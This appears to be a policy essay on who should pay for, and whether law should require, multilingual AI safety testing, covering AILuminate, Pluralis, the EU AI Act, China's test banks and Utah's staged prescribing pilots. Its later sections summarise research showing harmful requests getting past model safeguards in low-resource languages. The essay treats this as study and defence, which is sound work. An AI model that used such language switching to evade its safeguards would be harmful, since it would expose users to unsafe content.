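In a purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a set number of items at a set price. If the funder pays $60 for each item that passes review, a team that spends $45 per item makes a profit without having to finish first. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar commitment of $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A small university group would still need an advance to pay its annotators.

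Paying by the item also rewards suppliers for submitting careless work, such as unchecked machine translations, so a funder would need its own native speakers to check a sample before paying.

### AILuminate

AILuminate is the best-documented industry attempt to share a safety test. MLCommons runs it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit in Singapore. Its working group is open to anyone and has included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*.

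*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons commissioned its test prompts. More than 25 organisations came forward or already had contact with MLCommons, which invited six to submit full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on criteria including method, expertise and cost, and another member ran the process without scoring. Three suppliers won contracts after second interviews. Toloka, a data company that supplied prompts, had six weeks to deliver. It first wrote 200 example prompts with experts and then sent MLCommons a batch each week for review, according to Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*.

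The English test has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Half are for practice, and the other half are confidential and determine a model's official grade. Each category has 1,000 official prompts, some representing users who ask directly for something harmful and others representing users who know a few simple tricks. If the prompts were independent, a model that passed all 1,000 would probably have a failure rate below 0.3% on such prompts. An automated grader marks the answers, and models receive one of five grades from Poor to Excellent.

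This precision applies only to what the companies and researchers agreed to measure. On health, law, finance and elections, an answer passes if it contains a suitable disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the answer is accurate. An answer that gave the 15-year-old with the headache an invented maximum dose and suggested consulting a doctor would pass. A common rule like this is easier for many companies to accept and cheaper to grade, but a developer would still need its own test of whether the dose is right.

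MLCommons has been slow to add languages to its AILuminate safety benchmark. When it launched the English version in December 2024, it expected French, Chinese and Hindi versions in early 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The French version was ready by February 2025, when a Business Wire release said Chinese and Hindi would follow later that year. In early 2026, MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* described the Chinese version as limited and listed Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese as subjects of research.

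Money may be part of the explanation. MLCommons spent $8.2 million in 2024, up from $2.9 million in 2023, according to tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*. That spending covers all its work, including its well-known tests of computing speed. At the $45 an item assumed earlier, 24,000 prompts would cost $1.08 million per language, so seven languages would use up almost the whole budget. The real cost is probably lower, because suppliers could write variants of one prompt and combine machine translation with human revision.

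Almost all of MLCommons' 2024 revenue came from its programmes, and none came from donations. It is legally a business league, and it credits sponsors with making its safety tests possible. Companies that sponsored the AILuminate benchmark could have their models included in the first published results. MLCommons also tested models from the four developers of greatest public interest, so those developers couldn't avoid a grade by declining to sponsor the benchmark.

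The Asian expansion goes beyond translation, with partners in each country writing prompts about local law and custom and defining acceptable behaviour for their own cultures. In March, MLCommons set a target of at least six regions and 11 regional dialects, with a first release in the summer (*The Performance and Representation Gap*, 2026). In July, *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) described the result, a set of 6,448 prompts from six places in eight languages, each combining a short question with a photograph. One asks whether to give someone the clock in the picture, which is a poor idea in Chinese cultures because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. The set did not include Japanese, and the dataset had not yet been released.

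| Place | Distinct prompt ideas | Prompts including translations | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,000 | 3,000 | Contractors' workers |
| Taiwan | 390 | 780 | Volunteer researchers |
| South Korea | 300 | 1,050 | Volunteer researchers |
| India | 244 | 732 | Contractors' workers |
| Bangladesh | 243 | 486 | Volunteer researchers |
| Pakistan | 200 | 400 | Volunteer researchers |

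Singapore, with about six million people, supplied almost half of the prompts, while Bangladesh, with nearly 30 times as many people, supplied 8%. Contractors also did the work in India, which supplied few prompts, so paid labour alone doesn't explain the difference. Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation are partners in the project, and Parrish and colleagues expanded the Singapore set to cover more kinds of harm. In a shared project, coverage can depend as much on which partners bring the most resources as on where the users are.

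Pluralis can't yet help a buyer choose a model. Parrish and colleagues tested three models without naming them, and their automated grader missed roughly two-thirds of the unsafe answers from the safer models. Someone will therefore have to keep paying human graders after the prompts are finished.

### The joint language commitment

The Gates Foundation published a broader plan, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, with about 60 partners in 2026. Its five-year goal is to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages current models serve poorly to use AI in their own language and voice. The partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF, the World Bank, Britain's foreign ministry, and language groups such as AI4Bharat in India and Masakhane in Africa.

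The partners plan to build open language data, turn it into working tools and protect users' privacy and consent. Another strand, "Tracking progress honestly", covers benchmarks for measuring progress. Under the commitment, model-makers should also use these benchmarks, which would address a common weakness of academic tests, that model-makers don't use them.

The plan is mostly about access. It mentions that poor translation could lead to misunderstanding and bad decisions, but a benchmark that tracks access could show that a model understands spoken Yoruba without testing whether its medical advice is safe. If the partners succeed, many more people will use AI in coverage cells that nobody has tested. Adding safety tests would be fairly cheap by comparison. At the earlier prices, automated tests of 15 cells in each of 100 languages would cost about $1.1 million, nearly all of it for human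 checks.

The commitment doesn't specify a sum or what each partner must contribute. Some will supply data, and others money, software or local knowledge. This flexibility probably helped to attract so many partners, but it leaves each of them free to do little and benefit from the others' work, as in the example of the four developers. Public promises and the planned progress reports put some pressure on partners to contribute, and a published list of who has paid for which language would add more.

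### Paying once for the same result

Even when a test exists, several organisations may pay to run it on the same model. If three people grade every answer in one language's 15 cells, a run costs $67,500. A developer, a hospital, a university and a regulator that each ran the test would together spend $270,000 on largely the same information.

In an article on Hugging Face, the EvalEval Coalition says it wants testers to publish detailed results in a common format called Every Eval Ever. The format records how a test was run and can include the result for each item. The coalition provides software that checks the records and converts results from several popular testing tools to the format. Dozens of contributors have added results to a public collection. With item-level records, a university could spend its money on new questions or repeat runs instead of starting again.

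The coalition argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That claim seems too strong for agent tests. Using a result twice halves the cost per use, and choosing tasks of medium difficulty already saves at least that much. The argument is stronger for tests that require training a new model each time, since nobody has a general way to shorten them.

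A result is reusable only if the model version, system prompt and settings match. The hospital in the example would need new results if it added its own instructions. A regulator may also want to repeat a developer's test because it doesn't trust the developer's result. Publishing every question and answer could spoil a confidential test, so its records would have to contain item numbers and grades without the text.

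### Leaks, fashions and local control

A shared test has many users, and a leak through any of them spoils it for all. AILuminate limits this risk by keeping its official prompts and its grader's details secret. Only a tenth of the practice prompts are public. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official test. If a model failed 1% of 1,000 old prompts and 4% of 1,000 comparable new ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. A company that breaks the rules can face a permanent ban.

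Keeping test prompts secret creates its own problems. Outside researchers can't look for mistakes in prompts they can't see, and someone has to decide who gets access. Testers also reveal the prompts to a developer whenever they send them to its model, so they need a promise that the developer won't keep them for training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated tests can inherit contamination from their English originals, so they may have leaked before anyone uses them. It wants access to shared tests for weapons and cyber risks to be restricted from the start, and the test items to be replaced regularly.

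Changing fashions also do most damage to the replacement of test items, because funders tend to prefer launching a test to maintaining one. Replacing a quarter of the items in the $202,500 test each year costs $50,625, so four years of upkeep cost as much as the original test. A funder could set this money aside at the start. It could also publish a rule for choosing cells, based on the number of users and the severity of mistakes, and keep to it when public attention moves elsewhere. Britain's extra £120 million was a reasonable response to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but a teenager's painkiller overdose is unlikely to prompt similar funding.

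Shared money may also replace what developers would have spent. If a foundation pays for a Spanish test that a developer was about to write, the developer saves $202,500 and users are no safer. The foundation can reduce this risk by choosing languages too small for any developer to test profitably. Developers have a reason to exaggerate how many such languages there are. Their system cards offer a partial check, and the foundation could demand a full list of their private tests before paying for new ones.

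The people who supply the language skills may have little say over the finished test. MLCommons owns all the prompts that AILuminate's main suppliers write and can publish them. It has also paid for more local input. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts, half on hate and half on sex-related crimes, with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists, because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture.

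The Gates Foundation and its partners promise local ownership, which could mean that a university in Dar es Salaam owns the Swahili test, decides what counts as a failure and charges developers for each run. If four developers each tested one model a year at $15,000 a run, the university would earn $60,000 a year, enough to replace a quarter of the items. But a developer working in 40 languages might then have to negotiate 40 contracts, which is a reason for a common agreement that each local owner can join.

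A local owner doesn't automatically represent everyone who speaks the language. All four annotators who graded Hindi answers for Pluralis were Hindu, although India has around 200 million Muslims. Local law can also conflict with users' safety. Pluralis counts an answer as unsafe if it helps someone break the law where they live, which makes sense for its example of packing an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore. In a country that bans homosexuality, the same rule could penalise a model for helping a gay teenager find support. Separately reporting failures that rest only on local law would let developers and buyers decide how much weight to give them.

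## The case for legal duties to test

Shared funding can pay for a good Swahili test, but it can't make a developer run the test or fix the problems it reveals. Supporters of legal duties want the law to require both. They argue that a company that profits from entering a market should show that its product is safe there, as drug companies do before selling a new medicine. The argument is weaker for free users in poor countries, because they bring in almost no revenue. But developers presumably seek these users in the hope of earning money from them later.

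A common rule would also protect careful companies from losing business to competitors that skip testing. Suppose two developers plan to offer health advice in Hindi. One spends four weeks testing and the other launches at once, so the careful developer pays for the test and also loses a month of new customers. If the law requires both to test, neither gains by skipping it. However, a foreign developer outside the law's reach could still launch early, and nobody can hold back a model that people have already downloaded.

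### From pledges to permits

| Instrument | What the developer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keep a public promise | Nobody can enforce it |
| Published coverage table | Report what it has tested for each language and group | It can comply by reporting that it tested nothing |
| Minimum test | Run a set number of items for each language or group it serves | The cost is the same however few people use the language |
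| Liability for untested uses | Pay for harm in cells it has not tested | Few victims can prove what caused the harm |
| Staged permission | Show good results with a few users before serving more | A regulator has to be able to say no |

The instruments are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but the details can change the order. For example, a minimum test of ten questions would achieve less than an accurate coverage table that hospitals consult before they buy.

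### The New Delhi commitments

The best-known pledge on multilingual testing dates from February 2026, when India hosted an international AI summit. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

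The signatories promised to provide evidence on how people use AI, so that governments can judge its effects on jobs and productivity, and to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian technology ministry, which describes the aim of the second promise as the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". The Sunday Guardian adds that the companies will help develop tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages.

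Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "safety commitments", but the ministry's wording is about effectiveness, so a developer could keep the promise by testing only general knowledge. The published descriptions also don't specify a number of languages or test items, a deadline or a penalty.

Since the summit, signatories have published more about how people use AI than about how safe it is in each language. OpenAI has released detailed usage statistics through Signals, and Microsoft has continued its estimates of AI use by country. Both published such figures before the summit, so the pledge may have changed little. The recent system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still don't break down their main safety results by language.

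Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments but worry that they will become a box-checking exercise. They work for civil society and academic groups that met at the summit. They want independent testers to check the models, companies to publish detailed results regularly, and tests to fit local needs. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a translated American health test might have no questions about it. A company could run that test in ten Indian languages and truthfully report that it had met its commitment.

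### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't explicitly require tests by language or user group. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give regulators this documentation on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A developer that tested only in English could apparently comply by documenting those tests. Most open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties.

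Developers of the most capable models have further duties. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce "systemic" risks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. An optional code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

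- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health. But under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A wrong painkiller dose probably doesn't qualify, since much weaker models make the same mistake.

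The code's rules on evaluation never mention languages. They mention vulnerable groups once, in a list of optional ways to gather background information. Two rules might still lead to multilingual testing. Signatories must try as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about would, and their tests must match how people are expected to use the model. If an attacker could switch to Burmese, a test in English alone arguably falls short. A regulator could read the code this way, but a developer could reasonably disagree.

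Other parts of the code would be useful in a law on coverage. A developer has to update its risk report when use of the model changes materially, so a rapid rise in Uzbek users could be a reason for new tests. Evaluation teams need enough time, and the code gives 20 working days as appropriate for most risks, far longer than the few days some outside testers described to Axios. The code also lists gradual access as a possible safeguard, in which the developer admits more users as monitoring shows that the model is safe.

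The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement and August 2, 2027 as the deadline for older models. Enforcement has had little time to change what developers test.

The Act comes closest to requiring broad coverage in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. *Article 10*, on the European Commission's site, requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" and to suit the people and places the system is intended for. A developer selling a recruitment tool in Portugal couldn't easily defend testing it only on American applications. *Article 13*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the system's instructions to report performance for specific groups "when appropriate".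 Neither article sets a minimum number of test items or a maximum failure rate.

The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit, now have until December 2, 2027 to comply instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2, 2028. After those dates, the rules will still usually not cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, even when a teenager asks it about her headache, because coverage depends on the purpose the developer intends.

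### China's question banks

China has set numerical requirements in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, and the appendix with the testing details is "for reference". But officials use such standards when they register AI services that can influence public opinion, so developers have good reason to follow it.

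The appendix describes three banks of test questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Smallest sample that people test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

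The largest question bank must cover 31 kinds of risk, with at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political, violent or discriminatory risks and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the developer can choose how to use the remaining 870. An automated check of at least 1,000 questions accompanies the human check and has the same pass mark. Developers also have to test again after important updates to a model.

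The bank of questions that a model should answer prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The bank must cover subjects such as China's political system, religion, ethnicity, gender and health.

Each bank must cover every language that the service supports, but the minimum sizes apply to all languages combined. A service in 40 languages could split its 2,000 questions evenly, with 50 in each. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 25 per language, and passing all 25 would only rule out a failure rate above about 11% in that language. The developer could instead write 1,961 questions in Chinese and one in each of the other 39 languages. The pass mark also applies to the combined total, so with an even split, a model that gave unsafe answers to every question in three languages and none in the others would score 92.5% and pass.

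A total of 3,000 questions would cost $135,000 at the $45 per item assumed earlier. Developers must update the banks at least once a month, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions to replace, so a developer that changed one question a month would arguably comply. Replacing 5% a month would cost $81,000 a year, while replacing all of them every month would cost $1.6 million a year.

The standard also shows what can happen when a government defines harm. Its list of risks starts with content that incites people to subvert the state, and includes harming the national image. For some risks, including endangering someone's physical or mental health, the standard requires as few as 20 test questions. It lists inaccurate medical advice as a risk for specialised services such as medical information, and it doesn't distinguish between age groups. A state can use the same power that lets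 it require safety tests in Uyghur to make a model refuse questions about the treatment of Uyghurs. Any legal duty to test therefore needs a definition of harm that outsiders can read and challenge.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly. Many of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. They know what is practical, but they also had a reason to keep the requirements cheap to meet.

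### Liability for untested uses

A legislature could let developers choose their tests but make them pay for harm in cells they haven't tested. In the earlier example, bad health answers in one language do about $1 million of harm a year, and a $202,500 test leads to fixes that prevent half of it. Suppose a new law makes the developer pay for all the harm in an untested cell but only the usual 20% in a tested one.

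| Developer's cost in the first year | No test | Test and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for 20% of the harm | $200,000 | $302,500 |
| Developer pays for all the harm if it hasn't tested | $1 million | $302,500 |

A legal duty to test would make testing much cheaper for a developer than not testing, which would also remove the developer's reason to avoid finding out about failures.

But a fake test would be cheaper still. If the developer spent $1,000 on a few easy questions and a court accepted this as testing, the developer's total cost would be $201,000, because it would still pay for only 20% of the harm. The law would have to define an adequate test, perhaps by requiring a set number of independent items and having native speakers check the grades. Such a definition comes close to a minimum test, although developers could still decide which cells were worth the expense.

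Liability also depends on victims coming forward. A teenager in Mombasa may not trace her illness to a chatbot's answer, and suing an American company would cost more than she could hope to win. If only one in ten victims claimed compensation, the developer would pay $100,000 a year for the untested language and would again have no reason to test. Fines by a regulator avoid this problem because nobody has to sue, and they raise investment in safety in Tsoy's model.

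Lawsuits do little about a million slightly bad answers. They are better suited to rare, serious harms such as a death, where a family has reason to investigate and a lawyer has reason to take the case.

### Permission in stages

Utah lets companies widen the use of AI in medicine as evidence accumulates. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign "mitigation agreements" that waive certain rules for a company, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three stages:

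1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Physicians review the decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. They then check a weekly sample.

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin, which limits the damage a mistake can do.

If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the system's error rate is probably below 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it is probably below 0.6%. The weekly sample is meant to detect later changes, for example after a software update. If the error rate rose to 5%, a sample of 50 would contain at least one mistake 92% of the time. During the first stage, a physician can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient.

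These reviews may cost less than a test. If a physician charges $100 an hour and takes ten minutes per case, 500 reviews cost about $8,300. Writing a 300-item medical test at specialist prices costs $37,500. Patients also supply realistic questions, so no one has to invent them. The company pays for reviews as patients arrive, so if it has 40 patients, it pays for only 40 reviews.

The reported stages count patients in total, not by language or group. If 20 of the 500 wrote in Spanish and the physicians found no mistakes in their cases, the error rate for Spanish speakers could still be as high as 14%. An agreement could solve this by counting each language separately, so that a physician would approve the first 100 Spanish prescriptions regardless of how many English ones had gone well.

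Utah may already do something similar for types of drug. In an earlier pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to a law firm's account, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes a review of the first 250 patients, followed by another 1,000 cases. If each class is counted separately, 250 renewals without a mistake would put its error rate below about 1.2%. With a single count across all classes, a rarely prescribed class might go almost unchecked.

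People also disagree about who should decide when the evidence is good enough. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The AI office that signs the agreements exists partly to help companies get past regulatory obstacles. This is a reason to publish the review results before each stage, though it doesn't make the office's judgement wrong.

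Utah can set these terms because the law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the companies need its permission. Developers don't need permission for their chatbots to answer health questions in Burmese, so a government that wanted similar stages for chatbots would first have to prohibit some uses, a much larger step than waiving a rule. It would also have to deal with privacy. Patients in a medical pilot can agree to let a physician read their cases, but many people ask chatbots questions because nobody else will see them.

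### Would developers leave small languages?

The main objection to legal duties is that a fixed testing cost for each language would lead companies to drop the languages with the fewest users. Suppose a law requires tests of 15 cells in every language a developer serves. The number of users the developer needs in each language to recover the cost depends on the kind of test and the developer's annual profit per user.

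| Required test | Cost per language | Users needed at $1 profit each | Users needed at 10 cents profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items per cell, written and graded by people | $270,000 | 270,000 | 2.7 million |
| 30 items per cell, written and graded by people | $27,000 | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| Automated, with human checks | $10,770 | 10,770 | 107,700 |
| Automated, shared by four developers | $2,700 | 2,700 | 27,000 |

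The profits are assumptions, and the table excludes savings from the failures that a test prevents. It still shows that the objection is serious for the most expensive test and much weaker for the cheapest. If a law required the full human test, a developer earning 10 cents per user would lose money in any language with fewer than 2.7 million users.

Companies sometimes leave markets because of regulation. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and it returned after making changes. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 because a new law would have made it pay publishers. Neither case involved a duty to test by language. Italy has nearly 60 million people, and a country with 500,000 speakers of its own language would give a developer less reason to return.

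The four examples provide little direct evidence on withdrawal because none imposes a fixed cost per language. China's standard comes closest, but its minimums don't rise with the number of languages, so adding a language can cost almost nothing. This removes the reason to withdraw, but it also removes most of the information the test could provide about a small language.

If the duty covers only the languages that a service officially "supports", a developer could also avoid testing in Burmese by removing it from the list while the model continues to answer in Burmese. A better rule would cover the languages people actually use, which developers can measure automatically, so the developer would have to either test in Burmese or block it.

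Blocking a language could do more harm than leaving it untested. In the health example, bad answers do about $1 million of harm a year, but about 50 million answers a year are good. If each good answer is worth 10 cents to the person who asked, blocking the language prevents $1 million of harm but loses $5 million in benefits. Blocking is worthwhile only if a good answer is worth less than about two cents, or if people can easily get equally good advice elsewhere.

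The calculation can give a different result for the most dangerous subjects, so a law could allow a developer to restrict a model in one field instead of in the whole language. If nobody has tested the model's medical advice in a language, it could still explain in that language what a painkiller does, but decline to suggest a dose and tell the user to ask a pharmacist. The Swahili-speaking teenager would get less help than an English speaker, but she could still use the model for her homework.

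Exemptions by size are the simplest reply to the objection, but lawmakers have to choose between measuring the size of the company and the number of users in each language. The EU code gives small companies easier terms, such as less detailed reports. That helps a start-up but makes no difference to a large developer deciding whether to serve a small language. An exemption based on company size could even cover the main provider in that language, for example if a local company with 20 employees runs the most popular Yoruba health service. An exemption based on the number of users in each language would prevent withdrawal more directly, but it would leave the smallest languages untested.

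A subsidy could cover those languages. If an automated test with human checks costs $10,770 and would save the developer $5,000, a payment of $5,770 would cover the difference. The government would pay for results, so a developer that dropped the language would receive nothing. But many of these languages are spoken in poor countries, whose governments have more urgent uses for the money, and the developers pay most of their taxes elsewhere.

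A law that accepts a shared test as compliance would cut the cost further. Developers would also be less tempted to let competitors pay for the test, because any developer that refused to join would have to build its own. Samwald and colleagues already encourage companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. The law would need to allow other tests, because if a single official test had a mistake in its Burmese items, every developer would be falsely reassured in the same way.

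Disclosure avoids most of the risk of withdrawal, because a developer can stay in a language without testing it as long as it admits this. A coverage table for health advice might look like this, with invented figures:

| Language | Items tested | Failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| Hindi | 300 | 0 | 1% |
| Burmese | 30 | 0 | 10% |
| Uzbek | 0 | Not tested | Unknown |

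Publishing the table costs a developer almost nothing if it has already run the tests. Few teenagers will read the table, but a journalist in Tashkent might, and so might a health ministry choosing a chatbot for its clinics. The ministry could require a test in its own language as part of the contract, which would give the developer a reason to pay for one.

A public table is a bad idea for tests of dangerous abilities because it would tell attackers which language to try. Developers could give those results to a regulator in confidence, as signatories of the EU code do with their full risk reports. Ordinary users can't respond to a weakness they don't know about, so for this kind of harm the regulator would need the power to order a fix.

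## Whether safety shown in English holds in other languages

A developer that has tested 3,000 items in English and none in Uzbek has to enter "unknown" for Uzbek in its coverage table, though it might still make a good guess if English results predict Uzbek ones. The cost of coverage depends largely on how well English results predict those in other languages. If they predicted nothing, every language would need its own full test, and writing 15 cells in each of 40 languages would cost $8.1 million at the prices assumed earlier. If English results did predict the rest, the developer could write one full test for $202,500 and confirm the prediction with 30 items in each of the other 39 languages for another $52,650.

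### The gap since 2023

Early measurements suggested that English was a very poor guide to safety in other languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that harmful requests got past a widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English but 79% in low-resource languages (cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026).

Gaps measured more recently are often smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. These samples are too small to rank the five languages, but the difference between 35 unsafe answers out of 375 in those languages and none out of 75 in English is unlikely to be due to chance.

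The best models may have closed the gap in some languages. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores of 1.00 both in English and on a combined set of four languages that included English. Twelve weaker models scored 0.03 lower on average on the combined set than in English alone. Because English made up a quarter of that set, the combined scores understate the drop in the other three languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, so it must have averaged about 0.49 in those three. Two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the combined set than in English.

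Results for low-resource languages look much worse. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in 78 of these languages and found average rates of unsafe answers between 21.9% and 44.4% on requests that the models had handled safely in English. However, nine of the ten models changed rank when the method of calculation changed.

### Separating the causes of a failure

A model can fail a safety test in Swahili because it is unsafe in general, because the request is hard, because it handles Swahili badly, or because it has trouble with that particular request in Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* separates these causes statistically. The team put 315 harmful requests to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, ten times in each of ten languages. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61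 configurations and 1.9 million answers.

The method adds languages to the item response formula:

*P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ + δ − β − γ − τ)))*

*P* is the probability of a safe answer, *θ* is the model's general safety and *β* is the difficulty of the item in English. *γ* is the extra difficulty of a language for all models and items, and *τ* is the difference in difficulty specific to one item in one language. *δ* allows a particular model to be safer or less safe in a particular language. In English, *γ*, *τ* and *δ* are all zero. As before, *a* measures how sharply an item separates safe models from unsafe ones.

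Suppose *a* is 1, *δ* is zero and *θ* exceeds *β* by 3:

| Situation | Sum in the formula | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| The item in English | 3 | 95% |
| Swahili is harder in general (*γ* = 0.5) | 2.5 | 92% |
| This item also has its own gap in Swahili (*τ* = 2) | 0.5 | 62% |

A high *γ* is a reason to improve the model's safety training in Swahili, while a high *τ* is a reason to have a Swahili speaker read the item.

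But the two can be hard to tell apart, because a gap of 0.5 on every item would look the same as a language that is 0.5 harder. The team therefore chose 40 items that behaved most alike across languages, held their gaps close to zero, and assumed that most other gaps were small.

The gaps mattered about as much as the languages. *γ* was never larger than about 0.7, and the median size of *τ* was 0.46. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in *τ*, so knowing that a request is in Javanese and concerns theft barely helps predict whether it will cause trouble.

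Models that refused requests involving one type of harm tended to refuse others, which suggests that a sample in a new language can cover fewer subjects. But this pattern was weaker in a second dataset, and it concerns only requests that a model should refuse. It doesn't show that a model that refuses harmful requests in Swahili will also answer legitimate questions safely, such as what dose of painkiller is right for a teenager.

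### Models that do worst in English

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in any other language, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Counting models is fairer, since configurations of the same model behave alike, and English was the weakest language for six of the 16 models. The difference was largest for Grok, which failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3%, so its higher rate in English has little practical importance.

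A model can look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the question. The team checked Grok for this and found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of answers. With those answers removed, Grok still did at least six percentage points worse in English than in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations in the second dataset, though some of the affected models were different.

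Nobody has explained the reversal. It may arise because developers strike different balances between helpfulness and caution. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a model is safest in English and estimate its safety in other languages by lowering the English score by a standard amount.

### Predicting a language from the others

The team then removed all the results for one language and predicted them from the other nine. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer had received a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 depending on the language. Predictions based only on each model's overall failure rate scored 0.701, so knowing which items are hard in the other languages helps a lot.

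This is good evidence of partial transfer, but it does not show that testing in English is enough. The predictions used nine languages, so a developer with only English results would have less data to predict from.

AUC also measures only whether the predictions rank answers correctly, not whether the predicted failure rate is right. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will fail 2% of the time in Burmese, and the true rate is 10%. The AUC could still be high if the answers with the highest predicted risk were the ones that failed. A hospital in Yangon would care more about the true failure rate than about the ranking.

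A few results in a language add information that results in other languages can't supply. When the team removed random answers instead of a whole language, including *τ* raised the AUC from 0.887 to 0.939. When a language had no results, including *τ* made no difference because the team had no data to estimate the gaps.

### Evidence that protection does not carry over

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside small open models instead of reading their answers. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, *r*, is a direction associated with refusal. They then calculated the same difference in four African languages and measured how much of the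 English direction it retained:

*Share retained = (r_English · r_other) ÷ (r_English · r_English)*

A share of 100% would mean that harmful requests in the other language moved the model as far along the English direction as harmful requests in English did. A negative share means they moved it the opposite way.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
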